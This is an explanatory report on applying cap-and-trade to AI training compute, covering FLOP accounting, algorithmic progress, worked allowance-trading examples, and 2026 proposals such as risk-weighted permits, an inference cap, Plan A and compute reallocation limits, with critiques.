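# Tradable training-compute allowances: allocation, banking and revision of the cap

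## How would cap-and-trade apply to training compute?

A training-compute allowance would be a permit to use a fixed amount of computation in training artificial intelligence (AI) models. A government, or a group of governments, would limit the total computation that covered developers may use in a year, issue allowances that add up to the limit, and let developers buy and sell them. No government runs such a system. Several authors proposed one in 2026, and they took the design from cap-and-trade, which the European Union (EU) has applied to greenhouse gases since 2005.

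### The mechanics of cap-and-trade

The regulator sets a cap on how much of something all covered firms together may use or emit in a period, then divides the cap into allowances. In the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), the law behind the EU carbon market, one allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The regulator can give allowances away, auction them, or do some of each. A firm that can cut its emissions cheaply then does so and sells the allowances it no longer needs to firms that would find cuts expensive. The main attraction of this method over a fixed quota for every plant is that the regulator never has to find out which firms can cut emissions cheaply.

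The cap works only if each firm's emissions are checked against its allowances. In the EU system, each firm measures its emissions over a calendar year and has the figure verified. By 30 September of the following year it must surrender one allowance for every tonne, and the authorities then cancel those allowances. A firm that falls short pays a penalty, which the European Commission puts at €40 per tonne for the pilot years of 2005 to 2007 and €100 from 2008. The €100 now rises with consumer prices and had reached about €121 for 2022, according to *Understanding the European Emissions Trading System* by DEHSt, the German emissions trading authority. The firm must also surrender the missing allowances the next year. Otherwise, any firm that valued a further tonne at more than the penalty would pay to exceed the cap.

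Credit programmes resemble cap-and-trade but don't limit the total. The regulator gives each company a baseline and lets it earn credits for staying below it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which would cap the computation used to run AI models for consumers but not the computation used to train them, points out that total emissions under a credit programme can keep rising as an economy grows. Under a cap, growth in demand raises the price of allowances, but the total stays the same.

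### What a compute allowance would count

Current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters using large amounts of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes this as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Training consists of simple arithmetic on decimal numbers, and one such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

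*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a language model's training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data in tokens (words or fragments of words). Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, which gives the factor of six. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

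FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, not how fast they are performed. If 10,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they would finish a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 35 days; 5,000 of the same chips would need about 70. With one allowance per 10^25 FLOP, the developer would owe 1.2 allowances in both cases.

Sastry and colleagues think computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, which people can copy. Christoph notes in a World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, that cloud providers already track use by the GPU-hour (one hour on one AI chip). To convert GPU-hours into FLOP, an auditor would also need to know what fraction of the chips' maximum speed the developer achieved, because chips rarely run at full speed.

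EU law already relies on estimates of training compute. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that, under the guidelines to the EU's AI Act, training compute above 10^23 FLOP helps to mark a model as general-purpose, and regulators may classify a model above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider that reaches or expects to reach the higher threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and include its compute estimate and method. These thresholds attach duties to single models and don't limit the total compute that one developer, or all developers together, may use. However, they require large developers selling in Europe to be able to estimate the figure an allowance system would depend on.

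The harder accounting question is which operations belong to which model. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose, or distil a large model, which means using its output to train a smaller one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would count the compute of the original model, the fine-tuning and the data preparation towards a fine-tuned model, and would add the large model's compute to a distilled model's own. This method suits a per-run ceiling, which limits the compute behind any single model regardless of the allowances its developer holds. It would be wrong for an allowance account, because after one company had surrendered allowances for a base model, every company that fine-tuned it would have to surrender allowances for the same operations again. A government that wanted both an annual cap and a ceiling would therefore have to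 count the operations performed each year separately from those accumulated in each model.

### Better chips, better algorithms and effective compute

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives two reasons why training gets cheaper. Hardware progress allows newer chips to perform more operations per dollar or per unit of electricity. Algorithmic progress, which includes better model designs, training methods and data, allows developers to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Both reduce a developer's costs, but under a cap counted in FLOP, only algorithmic progress reduces the number of allowances needed to reach a given level of performance.

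Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one as f(C), such that training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old method on C operations. If the gain is 4 at 10^25 FLOP, the new method needs only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The gain depends on C because some improvements save a larger share of the compute in large runs than in small ones. A regulator who measured the gain in small experiments could therefore badly misjudge it for the largest runs, which a cap is mainly meant to limit.

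Multiplying actual compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) the term stands for the increase in compute that would have been necessary to reach a given performance had algorithms not improved. With efficiency set to 1 in a base year,

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Growth in the number of operations accounted for a factor of about 300,000, and algorithmic progress, based on image recognition, accounted for the remaining factor of 25. Counting only FLOP would have captured most of the growth in that period, but a cap that missed a factor of 25 would have been largely ineffective.

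Effective compute is closer than raw FLOP to what regulators worry about, but it is much harder to determine. It can be defined only relative to a chosen measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* adds that improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or better prompting, can raise effective compute substantially while using little actual compute.

### Two developers and one hundred units

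An invented example shows the effect of trade under a cap. Each allowance covers one unit of compute, defined as 10^25 FLOP. After using q units, the first of two developers values another unit at 90 − q million dollars, and the second at 60 − q million. These values are net of chip and electricity costs, so without a cap each developer adds units until another is worth nothing to it. The first uses 90 units and the second 60, for a total of 150.

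Now a government sets a cap of 100 units and gives each developer 50 allowances. At 50 units, the first developer would gain 40 million dollars from one more unit and the second would lose only 10 million by giving one up, so the second sells allowances to the first. Each allowance sold lowers the first developer's value for another unit by 1 million dollars and raises the second's by the same amount, so the 30 million gap closes after 15 are sold. The first developer then uses 65 units and the second 35. Both value another unit at 25 million dollars, which is the market price of an allowance.

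The first developer buys 15 extra units at 25 million dollars each, for 375 million. These units are worth between 25 and 40 million each to it, or 487.5 million in total, so it gains 112.5 million. The second developer gives up units worth an average of 17.5 million each to it, or 262.5 million in total, and receives 375 million, so it also gains 112.5 million. The total value of all units used is 5,850 million without a cap, 5,000 million with the cap but no trade, and 5,225 million with the cap and trade. Trade therefore reduces the cost of the same cap from 850 million to 625 million.

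Suppose the government had divided the 100 allowances in some other way. The developers would still trade until both valued a further unit at 25 million, and that happens only at 65 and 35 units. What changes is the money:

| How the government issues 100 allowances | First developer (uses 65) | Second developer (uses 35) | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, 50 to each | pays 375 | receives 375 | nothing |
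| Free, all to the first | receives 875 | pays 875 | nothing |
| Free, all to the second | pays 1,625 | receives 1,625 | nothing |
| Auction at the market price | pays 1,625 | pays 875 | receives 2,500 |

*Illustrative figures, in millions of dollars.*

The initial split of training-compute allowances affects who pays, but who uses the compute depends on trade. Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. They see its value as political, because a government can set the cap and let the legislature distribute allowances to win support without harming the environmental result or raising the overall cost. They also stress that the property holds only under certain conditions, in theory and in practice.

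One of those conditions, that developers take the price as given, looks doubtful here because the example has only two developers rather than a large market. They would haggle over the price, and any total payment between $262.5 million and $487.5 million for the 15 units would leave both better off. They might also fail to agree. AI developers compete for the same customers, so one that received all 100 allowances might leave some unused rather than sell a rival the means to train a competing model.

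Hardware and algorithmic progress have different effects in this example. If better chips cut the cost of running a unit by 5 million dollars, the developers' values become 95 − q and 65 − q. They still use 65 and 35 units, for a total of 100, but the allowance price rises to 30 million dollars. Hardware progress therefore raises the price of allowances without loosening the cap. Better algorithms have no such clear effect on the price, since a developer with a fixed target would want fewer units and a developer in a race might want more. Either way, the same 100 units produce more capable models.

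### The EU carbon market as the main precedent

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is the longest-running example of cap-and-trade in this report. It has covered power generation and energy-intensive industry since 2005, aviation since 2012 and shipping since 2024, in all EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It runs in phases, each with its own rules: a pilot from 2005 to 2007, in which the allowance price fell to zero, a second phase from 2008 to 2012, a third from 2013 to 2020, and the current one from 2021 to 2030. A single EU-wide cap replaced national caps in 2013, and it now falls every year. Installations in the system emitted about 1,033 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *emissions from energy and industry sectors have fallen by 50% since 2005* (2025). The European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU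 ETS)* reports that covered emissions have fallen by more than 50% since 2005. The Commission attributes part of the decline after 2008 to the economic crisis rather than the carbon price. The EU market also has far more participants and trading than any market among AI developers would. ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026) values EU carbon markets at €777 billion in 2025 and attributes about 62% of the trading to investment firms and banks.

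### Where a FLOP differs from a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide adds the same amount to the atmosphere whether a steelworks or a power station emits it. A better furnace lets the steelworks emit fewer tonnes, but doesn't change the effect of each one. A regulator who caps the number of tonnes therefore limits the cause of the damage directly, and doesn't need to consider who buys the allowances or what engineers invent.

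Neither kind of indifference is safe with compute. "Compute is not harm," as Christoph concedes, and the capability that a FLOP provides grows as algorithms improve. Suppose the cap is again 100 units and algorithmic efficiency doubles. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that such a doubling has historically taken about eight months. The developers surrender exactly 100 allowances and comply with the cap, but their effective compute is 200 base-year units, more than the 150 they used before the cap.

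Who holds the allowances also matters, because trading can make the largest training run larger without changing the total compute used. In the example, the first developer bought 15 units. If it puts its whole holding into one run, that run grows from 5 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A government that worries mainly about the most capable single model would therefore need a per-run ceiling as well as the cap, since the cap alone lets a developer use as many allowances in one run as it can afford to buy.

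FLOP are a more practical unit for the allowance than effective compute, which would require more allowances from a developer with better algorithms. The EU carbon market makes a similar adjustment for the gases it covers. The directive converts each gas into carbon dioxide equivalent by its global-warming potential, so a tonne of a stronger gas requires more allowances. This works because a gas has the same warming potential in every factory, and scientists can publish it in a table. An algorithm's efficiency varies with the task and the size of the run and changes within months, and the developers who know it best would need more allowances if they disclosed it. The rules around the allowance therefore have to adjust for algorithmic progress.

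Allocation, one of four design choices in such a scheme, determines who receives allowances and whether they pay for them. In a competitive market, this should be only a matter of money, but a market with a handful of rival developers may not be competitive.

Banking would let a developer keep an unused allowance for a later period. A carbon allowance saved from 2027 still covers one tonne in 2030, but a unit of compute saved for those three years would train a more capable model than it could have at the start. Banking could therefore move compute to the years when it is most potent.

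Price or supply control is a rule that steadies the market, either by keeping the allowance price between a floor and a ceiling or by withdrawing and releasing allowances as the number in circulation changes. For compute, the rule would have to work in a small market where one new training method could suddenly shift demand.

Cap revision is any change to the total after the system starts, whether by schedule, formula or new decision. In the carbon market, revision mostly means deciding how fast the cap should fall towards a known goal. A compute cap fixed in FLOP would allow more effective compute every year as algorithms improve, so the regulator would have to lower it at the pace of algorithmic progress just to maintain the original limit.

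## Who has proposed compute caps or tradable permits?

The proposals published in 2026 would limit different things: the compute in the riskiest training runs, the electricity companies use to run finished models, the growth of the whole economy, or the share of a company's chips used to develop better models. Of these, the proposal in Joel Christoph's February 2026 World Economic Forum article is the closest to a cap-and-trade system for training compute.

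### Risk-weighted permits for training runs

Under Christoph's plan, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, going by their compute and other signs of capability, and caps the compute available to all such runs in a given period. The regulator auctions permits, and developers can trade them. The number of permits a run requires depends on independent evaluators, who assess the developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse:

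permits required = training compute × risk multiplier.

Christoph gives no scale for the multiplier, so the numbers here are invented. A run of 40 units of compute would need 60 permits at a multiplier of 1.5 and 30 at 0.75. If permits cost 25 million dollars each, as in the earlier example, a developer that earned the lower multiplier would save 750 million dollars. That gives developers a strong reason to spend money on evaluation and security, and the regulator doesn't have to prescribe how.

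The multiplier also loosens the cap when its average falls. One hundred permits cover 100 units of compute at an average multiplier of 1, but 125 units at 0.8. If every developer improves its safeguards, or if evaluators become lenient, total training compute rises even though the regulator has issued no new permits. Trade can also raise the total. Twelve permits cover 10 units for a developer with a multiplier of 1.2, but 15 units if they are sold to a developer with a multiplier of 0.8. To hold total compute constant, the regulator would have to keep the average multiplier at 1, offsetting lower multipliers for careful developers with higher ones for others. Allowing more compute in safer hands may be acceptable, but the cap then limits estimated risk rather than the amount of compute.

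The timing of the evaluation also matters. If evaluators test the finished model, they can take its capabilities into account, and a developer that used better algorithms to train a stronger model on the same compute might need more permits. This would correct for some algorithmic progress, but the developer would start a run without knowing how many permits it would owe. If the evaluators decide before the run, the developer knows how many it will owe, but the evaluators can judge only its safeguards and record. Christoph doesn't choose between the two.

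He worries that developers will split their work to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs. With a threshold of 10 units, five stages of 9 units each would use 45 units and need no permits. Adding up all the compute behind a finished model, as a per-run ceiling requires, would close this loophole when the stages build on one another.

He relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement, so that compliance costs less than evasion. The penalty needed depends on how often auditors visit. If they would catch one evader in five, a developer that cares only about its average cost will cheat unless the fine is more than five times the price of the missing permits.

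Christoph would spend the auction revenue on auditors, evaluation facilities and safety work in countries that lack them. He hopes this will give middle powers and emerging economies a reason to take part, since most of them depend on a few countries for chips and cloud services. Participating states could also recognise one another's audits, so that a developer would not have to go through the same inspection several times.

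### An inference cap without a fixed total

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, first circulated in January 2026, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose a cap on inference, the running of finished models. They want AI companies to compete on efficiency instead of scale, partly to reduce emissions and partly to help academics and small companies that can't afford many chips. They leave training out because they fear that a cap on it would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They estimate that OpenAI alone performs around 10^27 FLOP of inference a year, roughly the amount of compute that the largest single training runs are approaching.

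Their allowances are units of power, for example one megawatt, that a company may use for inference during the year. Companies above a prescribed number of FLOP must take part. They receive allowances free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect them to move abroad if they have to pay, and they may sell unused allowances or save them for later years. The formula for each company's allocation comes from carbon markets:

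A = O × B × C,

where A is the number of allowances, O is the company's output, B is a benchmark and C is an assistance factor. For a steelmaker, O would be tonnes of steel and B the permitted emissions per tonne. For an AI company, Bornstein and Bedi take O to be the number of FLOP that the company itself performs, and B to be the permitted watts per FLOP. C is normally 1, but a government could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

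A company that needs E watts per FLOP can then perform F = A/E operations. Suppose it performed 100 units of inference last year, the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of compute, and C is 1, so it receives 100 allowances. If its chips need only 0.8 units of power per unit of compute, those allowances cover 125 units of inference. If it uses them all, its next allocation is based on an output of 125, so it receives 125 allowances, enough for about 156 units of inference.

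The total is therefore not fixed. Summed over all companies, with C equal to 1, the formula gives total allowances of B times total compute, so the supply of allowances grows whenever the industry does. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and expect this to reduce the number of FLOP. A lower benchmark reduces the power allowed per operation, but compute falls only if the regulator sets the benchmark below what companies can achieve. If the benchmark and a company's own rate both fall from 1 to 0.8, F still equals O, and the company can perform as many operations as before. In practice the scheme is a tradable efficiency standard, which is much less like a cap than like the credit programmes that Bornstein and Bedi contrast with cap-and-trade.

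They also offer a mathematical proof that companies would use less compute under their system. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a company that performs x operations has a loss, or error, of 1/x^k, where k is a positive constant, and pays a cost a for each operation. Without regulation it maximises

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax.

It keeps adding operations until the improvement from one more, kx^(−(k+1)), equals the cost a. This gives

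x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With trading, the company can also sell y operations' worth of allowances at a price b, or buy them if y is negative, provided that x + y does not exceed its limit F. An operation now costs it a in electricity and equipment plus b in allowances it could have sold, so its best choice becomes

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), with y* = F − x*.

Since b is positive, the company uses less compute than before. The algebra is correct, but the limit F doesn't appear in the expression for x*. A company with ten times as many allowances would perform the same number of operations and sell its unused allowances. The whole reduction comes from the price, which Bornstein and Bedi assume.

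An actual price has to bring buyers and sellers together. Take k = 1 and a = 0.01, so that an unregulated company performs 10 operations (in whatever unit is convenient). At an allowance price of 0.01 it would perform about 7.1. If there are many identical companies and each has allowances for 10, all of them will want to sell 2.9 and none will want to buy. The price falls to zero and every company goes back to 10. For the price to stay at 0.01, the regulator would have to issue allowances for only 7.1 operations per company. The missing condition is that sales and purchases cancel out:

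Σ(F − x*) = 0.

The same condition limits another of the paper's results, that a company with enough allowances can be better off under the system than without it. In the example, a company with allowances for 10 operations that sold 2.9 of them would gain. But each sale is another company's purchase, so companies as a group gain nothing from trade payments, and together they end up with less than when each chose its compute freely. The system might still be worth having for its effect on emissions, which the model leaves out.

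The proof treats F as a constant, but under the allocation formula each operation a company performs now earns it allowances later. If the company values those future allowances as highly as present ones, the effective price of an operation falls from b to b(1 − BC/E). That price is zero for a company exactly at the benchmark, which therefore has no reason to cut back. It is negative for a company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark. With a and b both at 0.01, such a company would perform about 11.5 operations, compared with 10 without any regulation.

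### A compute market to slow an economy

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies publish all their AI research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

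The plan includes tradable compute because even AI short of superintelligence would transform the economy. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the plan in the notes to an interview with its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. In the mid-2030s the participating countries pause at AI that outperforms top human experts but keep building chips, so the number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year. By 2032–33, gross domestic product (GDP) is growing at about 85% a year. Governments use compute cap-and-trade to limit growth to one doubling a year, and pay the proceeds to their citizens as a dividend. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, so the dividend becomes most people's income.

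*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, estimates in a footnote that world GDP would grow about 200-fold over the 2030s, even with severe limits on AI progress and robot production. That is about 70% growth a year. By comparison, doubling every year would multiply output by 1,024 over the decade.

This cap serves a different purpose from Christoph's. It limits how much work AI can do in the economy, while the agreement to pause limits how capable AI becomes. A regulator would also have to convert a growth target into a quantity of compute, which requires knowing how much each unit of compute adds to output. That figure keeps changing as chips and algorithms improve and as businesses learn to use AI.

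Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments would check that it did. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the initial verification hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars. Verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These are the planners' own estimates for a system that nobody has built. The planners put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if governments do adopt it.

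### Limiting the share of compute that goes to research

Two members of the same group have since proposed a limit that one company could start by itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap the share of an AI company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers, check for misuse or study safety. Larsen and Dean expect a rapid acceleration, or intelligence explosion, once AI systems carry out AI research themselves, and they estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay it by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A.

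The limit depends on audited disclosures. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the type of work, the user, the type of chip and the GPU-hours. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. It would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, partly with AI and partly by hand. It would then publish the percentage of compute used for each, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

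In an example disclosure from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for customers, 4% for safeguards against misuse and 4% for other research, while 7% stands idle. After reallocation, customers get 51%, safeguards and other research get 11% each, and capabilities research falls to 19%, which is still above the 15% limit.

Sorting the jobs is the hardest step. Capabilities research includes training runs, experiments with new algorithms, data preparation, and the AI systems that help staff with this work. If a company trains on its customers' conversations, the compute used to generate those conversations counts too. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't do much capabilities research under another name, but a company near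 its limit would try to do that.

The breadth of the category is also the proposal's main advantage over a cap on training compute. Algorithmic progress comes from experiments, many of them much smaller than the training runs a permit system would cover. A developer with too few permits for a large run could still use its chips to find better algorithms. Under Larsen and Dean's limit, it would have to use them to serve customers or do safety research.

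However, limiting the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research doesn't limit the amount. For every 85 GPU-hours the company adds for its customers, it may add 15 for this research. If it cut the research from 64% to 15% of its compute and then doubled its stock of chips every year, research compute would return to its old level after about two years. The rule also favours companies with many customers, because a start-up with no customers yet would find it very hard to build its first model with 15% of its chips.

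Rodriguez and Cox mention another split, 80% for customers and 20% for research, which Kokotajlo thinks the United States should adopt before inviting China to match it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government measure what the best models can do and adjust the required split accordingly. As another option, it proposes limiting how capable an AI system can be if a company uses it to automate its own research.

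### Ceilings that nobody can buy

A per-run ceiling, such as the one *Keep the Future Human* proposes, involves no allowances or market, so developers can't buy the right to exceed it. But a ceiling of 50 units would let ten developers each train one model of that size, or one developer train ten in a row, so it doesn't limit the industry's total compute. None of the permit proposals combines a per-run ceiling with a cap on total compute. Christoph's compute threshold only determines which runs need permits.

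### The case against caps

The most obvious drawback of a compute cap is the loss of research and the growth it would have produced. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites an estimate by Coffey and colleagues that regulation slowed economic growth by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. That figure covers regulation in general, so it gives little idea of what a compute cap would cost. The paper also puts the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at up to $35,000 per company per year, which would matter to a start-up but not to a developer that spends billions on chips. For the largest developers, the main loss would be the value of the training runs the cap prevents, which nobody can estimate without knowing what the models would have done.

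Governments are most likely to object on national security grounds. If building very capable AI takes enormous amounts of compute and gives the first country to do it a decisive advantage, a country that caps its own developers may hand that advantage to a rival. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese developers mostly build on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. This is plausible while China is behind, but less so as it catches up.

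A further difficulty for a government that caps training compute to limit capability is that scarce compute may speed up the algorithmic progress that erodes the cap. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American restrictions on chip exports pushed DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to find more efficient methods, with which it matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. They welcome this because they want efficiency. DeepSeek is only one company, though, and developers with plenty of chips have also become more efficient, so the evidence is weak.

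Chips also pile up while a cap is in force. Kokotajlo points out that if an agreement broke down after some years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute and go faster than if nobody had agreed to slow down. Plan A would deal with this by having the parties destroy the data centres built since the agreement. A training cap alone has no such safeguard, since companies could keep buying chips to serve customers and switch them to training when the cap ended. Reallocation has the same weakness, because it moves compute to customers without reducing the total.

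Some critics fear the monitoring more than the cap. Christoph himself warns that governments could use it to watch private research. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, rather than the chips in phones and laptops. Hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute because they exchange data too slowly and have too little memory. This answers the fear that ordinary people would need a licence for a computer, but it offers less reassurance to developers, whose research logs would be open to auditors or, under Plan A, to everyone.

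Séb Krier, whose objections appear in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, thinks Plan A gets much of the economics wrong, in part by assuming that AI will spread through society extremely fast. If he is right, the economy would never come near doubling in a year, so the cap would restrict nothing, permits would be almost worthless, and there would be little revenue for a dividend. Semafor's *View* is sympathetic to the plan's optimism about growth but compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

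The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, takes a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulate badly. They would first prepare, for instance by giving the government a better view of automated AI research and developing the technology to verify agreements, and would define the point at which such research becomes severely dangerous. They would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research only after developers had crossed that point. Larsen and Dean would start moving the same resources in January 2027, without waiting for a threshold.

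Fist and colleagues want any measure to target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, leave the spread of existing AI alone, impose little burden if the danger proves unreal, avoid penalising cautious developers, and not create powers that invite misuse. Bornstein and Bedi's inference cap does badly on these criteria because it would restrict the running of finished models, which is how existing AI spreads. Christoph's permits do better, since they cover only high-stakes training and reward careful developers. But the multiplier would give evaluators great influence over who can afford to train, and the permits would impose their full burden even if the danger proved unreal. That burden is the strongest argument for starting with audited disclosures, which any later compute cap would need anyway.

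| Proposal | What it limits, and the unit | Who gets allowances | Trade and saving | How the limit changes | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute in high-stakes training runs, weighted by risk | Developers, by auction | Trade yes; saving not mentioned | No rule given | Size of the cap, threshold for high-stakes runs, scale of the multiplier, saving, revision |
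| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Power for inference, in units such as one megawatt | Large AI companies, free, in proportion to their own compute | Both allowed | Benchmark falls as efficiency improves; total rises with compute | Value of the benchmark, threshold for taking part, any fixed total, how the market sets a price |
| Plan A, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox | Compute, to restrain economic growth | Recipients not named; sales pay for a dividend | Trade yes; saving not mentioned | Follows a target of at most one economic doubling a year | Unit of the allowance, starting cap, method of sale, saving |
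| Larsen and Dean | Share of each company's GPU-hours that goes to capabilities research | Nobody; each company has its own limit | No allowances to trade or save | 15% from January 2027, until a more durable agreement replaces it | A precise line between capabilities research and other work |

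## What does a fixed cap allow as chips and algorithms improve?

Christoph's permits would count training compute, Bornstein and Bedi's allowances would count electrical power, and Larsen and Dean would count GPU-hours. A cap fixed in any of these units allows more capable models as technology improves, but how much more depends on the unit:

effective compute = cap × FLOP per capped unit × A,

where A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year. Algorithmic progress raises A and so loosens every kind of cap. Hardware progress loosens a cap only if it raises the middle term.

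### FLOP, chips or electricity?

A cap in FLOP limits the computation itself, so better chips don't loosen it. A cap in GPU-hours allows more computation as the speed that chips sustain rises. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) treats five of Nvidia's H100 chips as equal to 16 of the older A100s. A developer that replaced its A100s with the same number of H100s would roughly triple its compute without needing another allowance. Capping the number of chips has the same weakness, and developers could also run each chip for more hours.

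Counting in H100-equivalents removes most of this problem. An hour on an A100 would count as about 0.31 H100-hours, and an hour on a faster future chip as more than one. But the regulator would have to publish a conversion rate for every new chip, and developers could still get more operations from the same allowances by keeping their chips busier. A developer that raised its utilisation from 40% to 50% of maximum speed would get a quarter more.

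A cap on electricity is the loosest of the four, because chip designers work to get more operations out of each kilowatt-hour. If operations per kilowatt-hour doubled every two years, the same electricity would allow 2.8 times as many operations after three years, before counting any algorithmic progress.

Some software improvements allow more training under one kind of cap but not another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out part of the calculation in a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. FlashAttention saves time and energy but doesn't change the number of FLOP, so it would allow more training under a cap on GPU-hours or electricity but not under a cap on FLOP.

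| Unit of the cap | Better algorithms | Faster chips | Chips that need less electricity per operation | Better use of the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Loosen it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| H100-equivalent hours | Loosen it | No effect if conversion rates are current | No effect | Loosens it |
| Chips or GPU-hours | Loosen it | Loosen it | No effect | Loosens it |
| Electricity | Loosen it | No effect unless they also save electricity | Loosen it | Loosens it if it saves electricity |

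A cap loosens most when it is set in the units that are easiest to measure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI chips by how ready they are. Data centres already meter their electricity, but the readings don't show whether it was used for AI training or a climate simulation. Cloud companies' billing records don't cover chips that a developer owns. The H100 has FLOP counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, auditors would have to calculate FLOP from chip-hours, speed and utilisation.

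The auditor would also need to know the precision of the arithmetic, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes each operation less exact, but on many AI chips halving the bits, such as from 16 to 8, roughly doubles the number of operations the chip can do in an hour. An auditor who didn't know the precision could therefore get a figure that is wrong by a factor of two or more.

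A plain count of FLOP also gives an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 32-bit one, so developers could save allowances by packing several small multiplications into one wide one. Taken literally, the count would miss training that uses whole numbers, because those operations aren't floating-point. The regulator therefore needs a table of weights that covers every type of arithmetic.

Weighting operations in proportion to their number of bits would create a new loophole. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, a developer that learned to train equally good models with 8 bits would get twice as much effective compute per allowance. A better weight would reflect how much an operation contributes to the finished model. An 8-bit operation might then count as 0.9 of a 16-bit one (an invented figure), and the regulator would have to raise that weight as low-precision methods improved.

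### How fast do algorithms improve?

The best-known estimate is about 3× a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It uses about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, training data, publication date and score on standard texts. The method starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls with size and data:

error = a/N^α + b/D^β,

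where N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and the other letters are constants. It then assumes that a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and finds the factors that fit the data best. The required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That amounts to 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

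This figure is dated, since its data stop in 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2–6× a year, taken from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar 2025 guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic.

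Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6×. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

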